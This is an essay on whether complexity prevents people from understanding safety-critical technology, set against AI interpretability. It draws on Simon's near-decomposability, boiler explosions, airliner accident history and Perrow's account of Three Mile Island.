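# Is complexity a fundamental barrier to understanding safety-critical technology?

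## What "complex" and "understood" mean, and the argument in brief

Most of today's artificial intelligence runs on neural networks, which are computer programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set by an automatic procedure. The companies that build these programs cannot explain how the programs do most of what they do. Some people think the programs are too complex for humans ever to understand. Others reply that steam engines, aircraft and living cells once looked just as opaque, and that sustained work explained a great deal about all of them.

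The dispute matters most for safety-critical technology, meaning technology whose failure can kill people or do comparable damage, such as an airliner's flight controls. This technology has to work in unusual conditions as well as ordinary ones, because accidents tend to start in unusual conditions. Scientific American describes an early case in which a researcher named Pomerleau trained a neural network to steer a vehicle, and it went wrong at a bridge. Pomerleau found the reason only after testing the software on many different images. The network had been using the grass at the roadside to tell which way the road went, and the bridge had no grass beside it.

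### Three senses of "complex"

Ladyman, Lambert and Wiesner (2011) point out in *What is a complex system?* that there is no concise definition of a complex system, let alone one that all disciplines accept. Much of the confusion comes from treating three ideas as one.

The simplest measure of complexity is the number of parts. By that measure, a car is more complex than a bicycle. *Concept and Definition of Complexity* (Standish, 2008) gives a pile of sand as a counterexample, since it has an enormous number of parts but is not complex.

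Complexity can also mean dense interaction. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist Herbert Simon (1962) called a system complex if it has many parts that interact "in a nonsimple way", so that someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction still can't easily work out what the whole will do. He thought many such systems are nevertheless manageable because their parts interact strongly within groups and only weakly between them, a property called near-decomposability. It lets a scholar study the dealings of two nations without tracking every interaction between their citizens. Simon warned that if important systems lack this structure, they may largely escape human understanding, because working out their behaviour would take more memory and calculation than people are capable of.

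Another measure, description length, is the length of the shortest complete description of a system. The sand pile can be described as "sand grains, this many", while a car needs a book of blueprints. Mathematicians make the idea exact by treating a description as a computer program. The complexity $K(s)$ of a string of symbols $s$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $s$ and stops. Repetition in a system makes its description shorter. Herbert Simon took a square of 64 letters with many repeated blocks, named the blocks, and rewrote the whole square in 35 symbols. A system with no such repetition is incompressible, meaning that no complete description of it is much shorter than the system itself.

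Something with a large number of possibilities can still have a short description. According to *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019), noughts and crosses allows 255,168 games, yet three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. Nobody knows a similarly short set of rules that would make a player unbeatable at the board game Go.

A random string has the greatest possible description length, although it contains nothing to understand. Gell-Mann and Lloyd therefore proposed counting only the description of a thing's regularities, not its incidental details. This matters for AI because a model could contain a great many incidental details and still have regularities that fit in a textbook.

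### Four grades of understanding

Like "complex", "understood" can mean several things. It can mean that someone can predict what a system will do, or that they can change its behaviour at will. It can mean that they have a mechanistic explanation, which accounts for what the system does by describing what each part does and how the parts interact. Or it can mean that they can assure other people, with good grounds, that the system is safe. Someone can have a later kind of understanding on this list without having all the earlier ones, as the bicycle shows.

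A riderless bicycle that is pushed and released will often steer itself upright for some distance. Engineers have been able to predict this since the 1890s, using a pair of equations for leaning and steering. The fuller version of these equations uses 25 numbers to describe the bicycle's shape and weight distribution. Textbooks explained the self-steering by saying that the spinning front wheel acts as a gyroscope, or that it trails behind the steering axis like the caster on a shopping trolley. Kooijman, Meijaard and colleagues (2011), in *A Bicycle Can Be Self-Stable Without Gyroscopic or Caster Effects*, built a bicycle with neither property. Extra wheels spinning backwards cancelled the gyroscopic effect, and the front wheel touched the ground 4 millimetres ahead of the steering axis. The bicycle still recovered from a sideways knock at speeds above about 2.3 metres per second.

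They could explain part of this. The weight at the front sits lower than the weight at the back, so it tips over faster and turns the handlebars into the fall. But they found no simple physical account of why the bicycle steers by the right amount at the right moment, only the mathematical condition that disturbances must die away in the equations. They could predict more than they could explain, so it is fair to agree with *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) that prediction is necessary for deep scientific understanding but not sufficient.

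Control needs even less theory. Children learn to ride a bicycle without any, and many adults cannot say how one is put together. Lawson, in *The science of cycology*, found that people often thought the chain ran around the front wheel as well as the back.

Assurance is a separate matter too. The equations leave out tyre slip, bending of the frame and looseness in the joints, and the experimental bicycle shook about 20 times a second, which they had not predicted. Anyone vouching for a bicycle has to consider these things, and may learn more from road tests than from the theory of balance. Assurance can also come without insight. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Explainable AI* (2023), a post on a theoretical computer science blog, describes a hypothetical fast method for solving a very large class of search problems. The method could find the smallest possible circuit for a difficult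 task without its users knowing why the circuit works. The computer scientist Ryan Williams replied that the same method could also find the shortest proof that the circuit does its job, though people might not be able to follow the proof.

Mechanistic explanation is still worth having, because it tells people where to intervene. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, and warn against looking for a single correct way to divide a system into parts. Treating a bicycle as two frames and two wheels joined by three hinges helps explain how it balances, but not why a frame cracks. An engineer would explain the crack by looking at the metal.

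Understanding can also be divided among people. The person who can solve the balance equations may know nothing about welding or tyre rubber, but a manufacturer employs people who know each. In *The opposite of simple is not complex* (2012), jessitron observes that in large software systems made of independent components, no single architect understands every part, and teams work together without knowing one another's code. So the fact that one person can't understand a whole system is a weak reason to call it incomprehensible. But this division of labour depends on near-decomposability, because if every component affected every other, each team would have to know everything.

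### Fundamental and practical barriers

A fundamental barrier is an obstacle that no amount of time, money or skill could remove, and any other obstacle is a practical barrier. Whether complexity is a fundamental barrier to understanding can depend on how much detail someone wants. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an essay on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the example of a burning log. Perhaps nobody will ever be able to say which fragment of wood will become the first ember to drift west, but people understand what fire is, why it happens and how to use it.

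Whether complexity prevents understanding can also depend on who is trying to understand. Lillicrap and Kording allow that people may one day understand a network trained on a complex task, but that this may also be impossible, or possible only for some superhuman intelligence. A practical barrier may be all that matters to the people at risk, because an explanation that takes fifty years to find won't help with a system that goes into use next spring.

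### What a neural network is

A neural network consists of simple computing units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes in several numbers $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n$, multiplies each by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function $f$:

$$y = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

Here $b$ is another adjustable number. The output $y$, called the neuron's activation, goes to neurons in the next layer. If the first layer's inputs describe the pixels of a photograph, the last layer's outputs might give the probability that it shows a cat.

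Nobody chooses the weights by hand. Programmers decide on the arrangement of layers, collect examples and write down a measure of error, the loss $L$. They start the weights at random values, and a program then repeats one small correction a great many times:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \nabla L$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $\nabla L$ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Each step changes every weight slightly to reduce the loss. Lillicrap and Kording note that the code for a network that learns to recognise objects can take fewer than 100 lines, while the trained network has millions of weights. They understood the code perfectly well but did not feel that they, or anyone they knew, grasped how the trained network worked.

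People invented this kind of training because nobody knows how to write the inside of such a system by hand. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Jamie Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) invite the reader to try writing a formula that separates dogs from cats given only pixel values. By contrast, programmers wrote Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s, by hand, so they can look up what any piece of its code is for.

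The phrase "black box" is misleading here, since a network's makers can record every weight and activation. The obstacle, in the words of Simon and colleagues, is "not *opacity*, but *complexity*". As of August 2026, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* still listed interpreting networks with billions of weights as an unsolved problem.

### The optimistic argument

1. People have repeatedly come to understand complex systems that once looked opaque.
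2. They succeeded for reasons that one can name.
3. Those reasons also hold for AI models.
4. So complexity alone is no fundamental barrier to understanding AI.

Two examples illustrate the track record. In 1903 the physicist Lord Kelvin wrote that biologists were returning to a "vital principle" beyond physics and chemistry, but biochemistry went on to do without one. Steam engines came before thermodynamics and helped prompt it. These examples are both successes, however, and a fair count would also include systems that capable people have studied for decades, with good data, and still can't explain. A few such systems would barely weaken the argument, but a large share would undermine it.

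People usually explain why some complex systems have been understood by pointing to their regularity, their separable parts and the freedom to experiment on them. Fire burns in much the same way wherever someone lights it, which suggests that there is something to understand, whereas lottery numbers show no such regularity. In cells, biologists have found a small set of circuits that recur. These explanations would no longer be convincing if the systems that investigators failed to understand also had these features.

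Most of the disagreement is about whether they carry over to AI. *Is intelligence understandable in principle?*, a shorter piece on the same website as the essay about fire, argues that AI models work too consistently across too many subjects for it to be chance. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that separately trained networks come to represent their inputs in similar ways, but admit that the degree of similarity depends on how one measures it. Lillicrap and Kording doubt the popular comparison with a gas, which physicists can describe by temperature and pressure without following each atom. Atoms in a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique and carry traces going back to birth, and they see trained networks as posing a similar problem. Experiments could count against the optimists, for instance by showing that an important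 behaviour depends on mechanisms scattered across a thousand places in a model with no common pattern.

The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds. The essay on the If Anyone Builds It website argues that people can understand intelligence, but it grants that a model like ChatGPT may have no short and complete description and could stay hard to understand after decades of study. Simon and colleagues expect a theory that would mostly predict broad statistics of training, and they acknowledge that it could not explain by itself what a model's internal parts mean.

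### The opposing argument

1. People can use an explanation only if it is far shorter than the system it explains.
2. What a capable AI model has learned has no such short description.
3. So any usable explanation leaves out most of what the model has learned, including rare cases in which accidents begin.
4. Nobody can vouch for a system's safety without an explanation that covers those cases.
5. So complexity is a fundamental barrier to understanding AI well enough to make it safe.

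Requiring an explanation to be short would seem too strict if engineers already relied on explanations that no single person could hold in mind, with each member of a team, or a computer, checking a part.

The claim about description length has the most support. Lillicrap and Kording argue that most of the information in a trained network comes from the world, and that the world is full of particulars. Balloons, for example, are made of rubber or foil, often have a child or a clown holding the string, and are red in a famous song. No one could derive those facts from a general principle. They report that researchers could not readily shrink networks for a standard image-recognition test below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that even the shrunken networks made no sense to a human reader. They say their pessimism would be proved wrong if there were a language in which a programmer could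 write a strong image recogniser or Go player directly, without training a network.

Omissions in an explanation are less dangerous when people know where they are. A mechanic's explanation of the gears in a car's differential omits the way teeth wear down and slip, but the mechanic knows this. If the limits of explanations of AI models were as easy to see, the claim that their omissions make them unsafe to rely on would be weaker.

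The remaining assumption is that safety requires explanation, which even some sceptics reject. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone can explain a huge model briefly, but they think developers can make progress on safety without such an explanation. Their view would be supported by a technology that people had long used safely even though its makers could not explain how it worked.

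## How engineers made complicated machines understandable

Engineers design an airliner in pieces, test many of the pieces separately and decide in advance how they will join. In other words, they try to make it nearly decomposable. Herbert Simon explained one advantage of building things this way with a story about two watchmakers.

### Building in pieces

The watchmakers Hora and Tempus make watches of about 1,000 parts each. Customers keep telephoning, and an unfinished assembly falls to pieces whenever its maker puts it down to answer. Tempus builds each watch as a single assembly. Hora makes groups of ten parts that hold together once complete, joins ten groups into a larger unit, and joins ten units into a watch. Each watch takes Hora 111 assemblies (100 + 10 + 1), but a phone call undoes at most the small one in progress.

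Suppose there is a 1% chance of an interruption while either man adds a part, so that the chance of adding it safely is $q = 0.99$. Let $E_n$ be the average number of steps needed to complete an assembly of $n$ parts. The watchmaker first has to reach $n-1$ parts and then take one more step, and with probability $1-q$ that step fails and the whole job begins again:

$$E_n = E_{n-1} + 1 + (1-q)E_n$$

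Starting from $E_0 = 0$, this gives

$$E_n = \frac{q^{-n} - 1}{1 - q}$$

Tempus, with $n = 1000$, needs about 2.3 million steps per watch. An assembly of ten parts takes about 10.6 steps, so Hora's 111 assemblies take about 1,170. Tempus therefore needs roughly 2,000 times as many steps as Hora.

Simon's own estimate of the ratio was about 4,000. He assumed that each of Hora's attempts took five parts' worth of work, which is about right for an attempt interrupted by a phone call. But nine in ten attempts succeed, and each of those takes ten parts' worth, so the true average is about 9.6. Correcting this roughly halves the ratio but doesn't change his conclusion.

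The story is about how complicated things come to exist. Simon thought that nature contains so many systems made of parts within parts because those are the ones that had time to evolve. Another of his examples is closer to how people find things out. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, and a burglar who tries combinations blindly will need, on average, about fifty billion billion attempts. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, the burglar can work on one dial at a time and needs an average of about 500. The safe still has the same number of possible combinations, but the burglar can now check each dial without getting all the others right first.

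Simon illustrates near-decomposability with a building. Its outer walls let no heat through, the walls between rooms let a little through, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within a room will even out in a few hours, while the rooms still differ from one another. After a few days, the whole building will be at nearly the same temperature. Each room therefore behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run the rooms affect one another only through their average temperatures. Anyone tracking the slow changes needs only one thermometer per room.

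Very few conceivable systems have this property, as Simon acknowledged, although he thought it common among systems that actually exist. The number that qualify depends on how weak the links between groups have to be. This matters for safety because a link weak enough to ignore in normal operation may still spread a failure from one group to another. Engineers have an advantage over people who study nature because they can choose how to divide a system into parts, but they still have to find out whether those parts are as separate as they intended.

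### Steam engines and boilers

People used steam engines for more than a century before anyone had a theory of them. By 1712 Thomas Newcomen had an engine pumping water out of an English coal mine. It filled a cylinder with steam, then sprayed in cold water to condense the steam, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down. In the 1760s James Watt noticed that the engine wasted most of its heat reheating the cylinder after each spray. He moved the condensing into a separate vessel, so that the cylinder could stay hot and the vessel cold. In the 1770s John Smeaton varied the proportions of an experimental engine, measured the results, and greatly improved Newcomen's design without changing its principle.

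The theory began with Sadi Carnot in 1824, and Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) put it into something like its modern form around 1850. It leaves out nearly everything about the machine. The largest share of its heat that any engine can turn into work depends on just two temperatures, measured from absolute zero:

$$\eta_{\max} = 1 - \frac{T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{hot}}}$$

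An engine with steam at 180°C and a condenser at 40°C cannot turn more than about 31% of its heat into work, however its builder arranges the valves and pistons. This limit is one of the best examples of a short explanation that covers a wide variety of complicated machines, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the boiler will burst.

Boilers burst more often after 1800, when builders in Britain and the United States began using steam at several times atmospheric pressure. In 1848 the US Commissioner of Patents counted about 230 explosions on American steamboats since 1816, with more than 2,500 deaths. People disagreed about the cause, and many believed that overheated boilers turned water into explosive hydrogen. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, used federal money to test such ideas on experimental boilers. Its committee rejected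 the hydrogen theory and measured how boiler iron weakens at high temperatures. Congress passed a weak inspection law in 1838 and a stricter one in 1852, which required pressure tests and licensed engineers. The stricter law did not prevent the worst disaster, in April 1865, when the *Sultana*, a badly overloaded Mississippi steamboat with a patched boiler, exploded near Memphis and more than 1,100 people died.

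The physics that boiler makers most needed was much simpler than thermodynamics. If a thin cylinder has radius $r$ and wall thickness $t$, steam at pressure $p$ stretches the metal around the circumference with a stress of

$$\sigma = \frac{pr}{t}$$

In a boiler 1.5 metres across with walls 12.5 millimetres thick, steam at ten atmospheres puts a stress of about 60 megapascals on the metal. Boiler steel of around 1900 broke at about 380 megapascals. Engineers left a margin this large because they knew that the formula for calculating the stress ignored rivets, rust and bad workmanship.

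Safety margins were sometimes not enough. In March 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people. A crack had grown unseen where two riveted plates overlapped. Massachusetts issued boiler rules in 1907, and in 1914 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers followed with a national code that specified materials, joints, wall thicknesses and safety valves. Over the following decades explosions became much rarer, although working pressures kept rising.

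Boilers became safe through a one-line calculation of strength, a generous margin for everything the calculation left out, inspectors, and rules that people wrote after fatal boiler accidents. The theory of heat contributed little. Optimists tend to cite steam as a case in which theory caught up with practice, which is true of efficiency but not of safety.

### The safety record of airliners

Commercial aeroplanes had 51 fatal accidents in 1929, about one for every million miles flown, according to John Downer's (2017) review of Carl Macrae's book *Close Calls*. For the jet age, the MIT professor Arnold Barnett has calculated how many passengers board an aircraft for each one who dies. Airline Pilot Central's *New Study Shows Air Travel is the Safest It’s Ever Been* gives his figures for five decades, and MIT News adds those for the most recent period.

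| Period | Passenger boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The improvement has continued since. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists 645 fatal accidents to commercial jets from 1959 to 2025, only 31 of them in the last ten years. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, includes propeller aircraft in its count and reports one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights for 2021 to 2025. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026), which covers only Western-built jets with more than 40 seats and a few others, reports 0.09 fatal accidents per million flights for 2025.

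Boeing and Airbus both omitted the worst crash of that year because investigators had not yet classified its cause. On 12 June 2025 an Air India Boeing 787 crashed soon after take-off from Ahmedabad and killed 260 people, 19 of them on the ground. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026), one of the 242 people on board survived. Including the crash would raise Airbus's rate for the year from 0.09 to about 0.11, still a small fraction of the rates of the 1960s.

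### Downer's argument

The usual explanation for this record is that engineers calculate and test everything and regulators check their work. Downer argues in *Rational Accidents* (2023) that calculation and testing could not have produced such reliability on their own.

The accident record implies that a jetliner's critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours of operation. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can confirm the figure by running test aircraft. Engineers have to derive it from theories, models and shorter tests, which have to capture whatever might go wrong in that time. Downer argues in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that this gets harder as the reliability target rises. A system that is 99.99% reliable may fail once in 10,000 hours, so its designers have to consider conditions that occur about that often.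 At 99.999%, they have to consider conditions ten times rarer. Each further nine makes it more likely that something they have not considered will make the calculation wrong.

Engineers partly get around this with redundancy, which means fitting a spare. Suppose each of two computers has a one in 100,000 chance of failing during a given hour. If the failures are independent, the chance of both failing in that hour is one in ten billion, which is too low for anyone to demonstrate by testing. Many reliability calculations rely on redundancy, and *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) examines its ambiguities. The obvious weakness is the assumption of independence. Two computers with the same software fault may fail together, which would make the multiplication invalid.

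Downer's most detailed case is about a wall of this kind. On 28 April 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 was flying between two Hawaiian islands at 24,000 feet when 18 feet of its fuselage tore away. A flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, died, and the pilots landed the plane with everyone else alive. Boeing had designed the fuselage to prevent this. Straps divided its metal skin into panels ten inches square. When a crack reached a strap, it was supposed to turn aside, so that one panel would flap open and let the air out gently. The design allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long.

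Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, describes the tests behind this design. Boeing's engineers thought the biggest tears would come from broken engine blades, so they drove two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section, and the skin flapped open as they had intended. They also pressurised and depressurised a half-section of fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number planned for the aircraft's life, and found no major cracks. But that section was new and properly glued, and they tested it in a dry laboratory. The Aloha aircraft dated from 1969, had flaws in the glue between its metal sheets, and had spent years in warm salty air. Salt water got between the sheets, corroded them and strained the rivets. Tiny cracks grew from a row of neighbouring rivet holes, then quickly joined into a single crack that the straps could not stop.

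Downer calls this an epistemic accident, or in his later work a rational accident, meaning one that results from a false belief that engineers had good reason to hold. In the accidents that the sociologist Charles Perrow made famous, by contrast, several trivial faults combine. Downer expects epistemic accidents to be more common in novel designs, and to recur until someone finds the false belief. The de Havilland Comet, for example, was the first jet airliner, and two of them broke up in the first four months of 1954 before investigators worked out that the corners of its square windows concentrated stress in the metal.

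The Aloha accident may have been more foreseeable than Downer suggests. The industry already knew that some early 737s had flaws that made their skin crack. US accident investigators blamed Aloha's maintenance programme, though the airline replied that it had complied with every rule. Downer answers that a fully representative test would have needed hundreds of aircraft and several decades. That is a good reason to think that tests will always miss some combination of age, climate and workmanship, but it does less to show that nobody could have caught this one.

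If calculation was not enough to account for the record, Downer's explanation is experience. Manufacturers investigated their failures at great expense and corrected the beliefs behind them. They also kept their designs much the same for decades, so that the lessons of one aircraft still applied to the next. They were slow to replace aluminium with lighter composite materials, for example, because they would have had to give up most of what they had learned about how aluminium ages. In 1980 the head of the US Federal Aviation Administration told Congress that understanding aircraft was "a fifty-, sixty- or seventy-year process". Manufacturers could also learn from their competitors. The National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) recounts how Boeing and Douglas applied the lessons of the Comet to the 707 and DC-8, which took most of the Comet's market.

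### Are aircraft safe because people understand them?

Downer's history shows that engineers gained much of their understanding of aircraft after the aircraft were in service, so safety was not simply the result of understanding them first. By the time of the Aloha accident, 737s had carried passengers for about twenty years on the basis of a mistaken belief about cracks.

But learning from failures depends on explanation. The damaged 737 showed only that one old aircraft had failed. Airlines could tell which other aircraft were in danger, and where to look, only once they had an explanation of how glue, salt water, rivets and a row of cracks had led to the damage. Similarly, the explanation of the Comet crashes let designers change the windows of aircraft that had not yet flown. Without such explanations, the industry would have had to withdraw each type that failed, or keep flying it and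 hope it didn't fail again. So it seems fairer to say that aircraft are safe because people came to understand their failures, one at a time, in machines that changed slowly enough for the explanations to stay true.

This knowledge is more limited than a complete mechanistic explanation of the aircraft, and it doesn't transfer well to other designs. Knowing how aluminium skin cracks around rivets is of little use to someone building with carbon fibre. Downer concludes that people should be sceptical when other industries claim reliability like that of jetliners without a comparable history.

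The strongest evidence against Downer comes from Airbus, which gives new technology more of the credit for safety than he does. It sorts jets into four generations, whose ten-year average rates of fatal accidents, from oldest to newest, are 2.45, 1.11, 0.14 and 0.04 per million flights. The fourth generation began in 1988 with the A320, on which computers carry the pilot's commands to the wings and tail and keep the aircraft within safe limits. Although this was a large innovation in a critical system, Airbus finds that accidents from loss of control in flight are 91% rarer in the fourth generation than in the third. If novelty is as dangerous as Downer believes, the new jets should have done worse.

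The comparison has three weaknesses. Airbus has an interest in the result, since its aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025. The first generation's figure dates from the early 1980s and the second's from the late 2000s, so they also reflect the pilot training and air traffic control of those periods. Each generation's curve starts only in its tenth year of service, so it leaves out any early years with more accidents. The comparison between the third and fourth generations is more reliable, because both averages run to 2025. It suggests that a well-chosen innovation can greatly improve safety. Accident investigation contributed to the choice, though, because designers could target loss of control only once they knew how many people it was killing.

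Composites offer another test. The Boeing 787, whose fuselage is mostly carbon fibre, entered service in 2011 and had no fatal crash until Ahmedabad, where the aircraft lost engine thrust. So far, the new material has not caused the accidents that Downer's argument might suggest. But the Aloha 737 was 19 years old when its fuselage failed, and no 787 in airline service has reached that age.

Even old designs can surprise their makers. In late 2025, 37 years after the A320 entered service, European and US regulators required a software fix across the A320 family because of concern that solar radiation could corrupt data in its computers. *Solar radiation and aircraft electronics* (Learmount, 2025) reports that airlines applied the fix so quickly that British flights were barely disrupted, and that only about 100 aircraft were still waiting for it by 1 December.

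Accidents can happen even when engineers understand the technology involved. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 over Oregon, apparently because someone had failed to fit the bolts that held it. Downer found the accident more worrying because bolts are so well understood, since a company that misses them may also be neglecting the expensive, hard-to-justify practices behind the industry's safety record.

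### What steam and aviation have in common

Boiler and aircraft engineers both designed interfaces that let them think about one part of a machine at a time. An engine builder needed to know the pressure and temperature of the steam leaving the boiler, but very little about the furnace. The straps in the 737's skin similarly let an engineer think about one panel without thinking about the whole fuselage. Such boundaries depend on assumptions about what cannot cross them, and both the Brockton boiler and the Aloha 737 failed because a crack ran along a riveted overlap where it was hard to see. The designed boundaries still helped investigators, who could compare the wreckage with drawings and identify exactly which assumption had failed.

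Slow change was partly a choice. In the early years of steam, pressures rose faster than anyone learned to contain them, and boiler explosions injured and killed passengers and stokers. Boiler codes slowed change by fixing which materials and joints a builder could use. In aviation, regulators scrutinize a new design more than a light modification of an old one, which encourages manufacturers to stay close to what they know. Downer notes that nobody has managed to define a light modification precisely, so the classification depends a good deal on the manufacturer's honesty.

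The failures were also small enough to learn from. Even after the deadly *Sultana* explosion, an industry and a government remained to inspect thousands of similar boilers. A crash usually destroys one aircraft out of hundreds of the same type, and engineers can then repair the others. As crashes become rarer, airlines have fewer to learn from and must learn from near misses instead, as Downer observed in the LSE review of Macrae's book. The evidence often survives a near miss. The Aloha crew landed their aircraft at Kahului airport, where investigators could examine the torn metal rivet by rivet. Downer thinks other 737s would surely have failed in the same way if the aircraft had disappeared into the Pacific.

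## When interacting parts cause accidents no one foresaw

The Brockton boiler and the Aloha 737 each failed because of a crack. In *Normal Accidents* (1984, updated 1999), Perrow described a different kind of accident, in which several faults, each trivial on its own, combine in a way nobody planned for. He argued that some technologies are bound to have such accidents, however well people run them.

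### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

One of Perrow's examples is the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which grazed a sunken wreck in the Mississippi near New Orleans. The wreck cut a gash where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, and leaked past the seal around a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. Perrow called this interactive complexity, which means that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't see. It has little to do with the number of parts. He counted universities as complex but called fighter plane production linear, because its steps mostly affect one another in the expected order.

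Perrow's other dimension is tight coupling, the absence of slack, which lets a disturbance in one part reach others before anyone can step in. In a tightly coupled plant, the process can't wait, the steps have to happen in a fixed order, and there are few substitutes except those the designers provided. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can take over if a professor falls ill. Railways are tightly coupled but mostly linear. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow thought this combination makes system accidents inevitable. He defined a system accident as the "unanticipated interaction of multiple failures" and called such accidents normal because they follow from the nature of the system, not because they are common.

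He had several reasons for thinking engineers could not prevent them. Parts fail in every system, and nobody can check every combination of failures. The Three Mile Island nuclear plant had between one and two thousand valves. Even 1,000 valves make 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, not counting the pumps, gauges and people. Safety devices add more parts that can fail. In 1966, a piece of zirconium added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

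Perrow thought better management would not solve the problem either. Tightly coupled systems need central control, because one person's improvisation can upset everything else, but people on the spot need to improvise when parts interact unexpectedly. A 1985 review of *Normal Accidents* in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law* reports his conclusion that people should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

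### Three Mile Island

Perrow developed his theory after the accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. The reactor heated a loop of water kept under enough pressure to stop it boiling. This water passed its heat to a second loop, where water turned to steam and drove a turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, with a cushion of steam at the top, controlled the pressure in the first loop. Operators also used the water level in the pressurizer to judge whether the reactor had enough water.

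Just after four in the morning, the pumps supplying the second loop stopped, probably because water had leaked into the air lines that controlled some valves. Nothing was carrying heat away from the first loop, so its temperature and pressure rose, and a relief valve on the pressurizer opened to let steam out. Eight seconds into the accident, control rods dropped into the reactor and stopped the chain reaction. As after any shutdown, the fuel still produced about 6% as much heat as before and needed cooling. The relief valve should have closed five seconds after the rods dropped, but it stuck open.

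A light on the control panel suggested that the relief valve had closed. Perrow (1981), in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, explains that the light showed only that the valve had been signaled to close, not whether it had closed. The emergency pumps for the secondary loop had also started, but two valves in their pipes were shut, and a maintenance tag covered one of the lights that would have revealed this. An operator found the shut valves after eight minutes. They did little to damage the reactor, but they helped distract the crew from the open relief valve.

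The operators then saw the pressure in the first loop falling, which suggested a leak, while the water level in the pressurizer was rising, which suggested too much water. Their training had not prepared them for this combination. Water was escaping through the stuck valve, and as the pressure fell, the water around the fuel began to boil. The steam pushed water out of the reactor and up into the pressurizer, so the level there rose as the reactor emptied. According to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the NRC, the agency that regulates American reactors, no instrument measured the water level in the reactor, because in normal operation the vessel was always full.

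Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically began adding about 3,800 litres of water a minute. The operators had learned never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because without its steam cushion they would have trouble controlling the pressure. So they shut down one pump and cut the other to less than 400 litres a minute. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that if the operators had left the pumps alone, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open.

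There were other clues. The drainpipe below the relief valve was hot, but it had been hot for weeks because of a small leak. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and one operator said later that he would have liked to throw away the alarm panel. The main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam as well as water, and the operators shut them down to protect them. Someone closed a backup valve after 2 hours and 22 minutes. By then the top of the core was out of the water, but no one restored the full emergency flow for almost another hour, and part of the core melted. The radiation that escaped gave people in the area an average dose of about a sixth of that from a chest X-ray.

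Perrow said that unforeseen interactions between parts are incomprehensible "for some critical period of time". At Three Mile Island, the operators did not realise for more than four hours that the core was in danger of losing its water, although investigators later reconstructed the sequence of events to a tenth of a second. Complexity was therefore a practical barrier to understanding the accident rather than a fundamental one, but the operators needed the explanation during those hours.

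Some engineers also appear to have foreseen the accident at Three Mile Island. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. The plant was running at only 9% of full power, and they found the fault before it did any damage. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, wrote a memo urging the company to warn its customers. The President's Commission noted that the memo came 13 months before the Three Mile Island accident and led to no new instructions. Another engineer, at the Tennessee Valley Authority, had independently described how such an accident would unfold.

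Perrow answered that warnings stand out only in hindsight. Power companies sent the NRC about 2,000 reports a year of events that might affect safety, and operators could use a warning only if they knew which kind of accident they were having. The instructions that Babcock & Wilcox issued afterwards proved dangerous at another plant within months. Perrow's point is fair for the 2,000 reports but less convincing for the memo, since engineers at the company had singled out this danger beforehand and pressed for an answer for months. *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?* (Hopkins, 2001) argues that management failures explain the accident better than Perrow's theory does. The Commission thought an accident like this was "eventually inevitable", but it blamed poor training, confusing procedures and a badly designed control room, all of which people could improve.

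### Organisations that seldom fail

In the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley looked for organisations that ran dangerous, hurried operations with very few serious accidents. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) described flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. Half of a carrier's officers left each year, and almost the whole crew changed every forty months. No one knew every task involved in launching and landing aircraft. The Navy coped by training constantly, so that nearly everyone on board was teaching one job while learning another. When it shortened one ship's preparation by two weeks to save money, the crew managed, but at visibly higher risk.

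Carrier crews also had an answer to Perrow's dilemma about central control. Their formal hierarchy was steep, but even the lowest-ranked sailor on deck had a duty to stop flight operations on seeing danger, and nobody would punish a false alarm.

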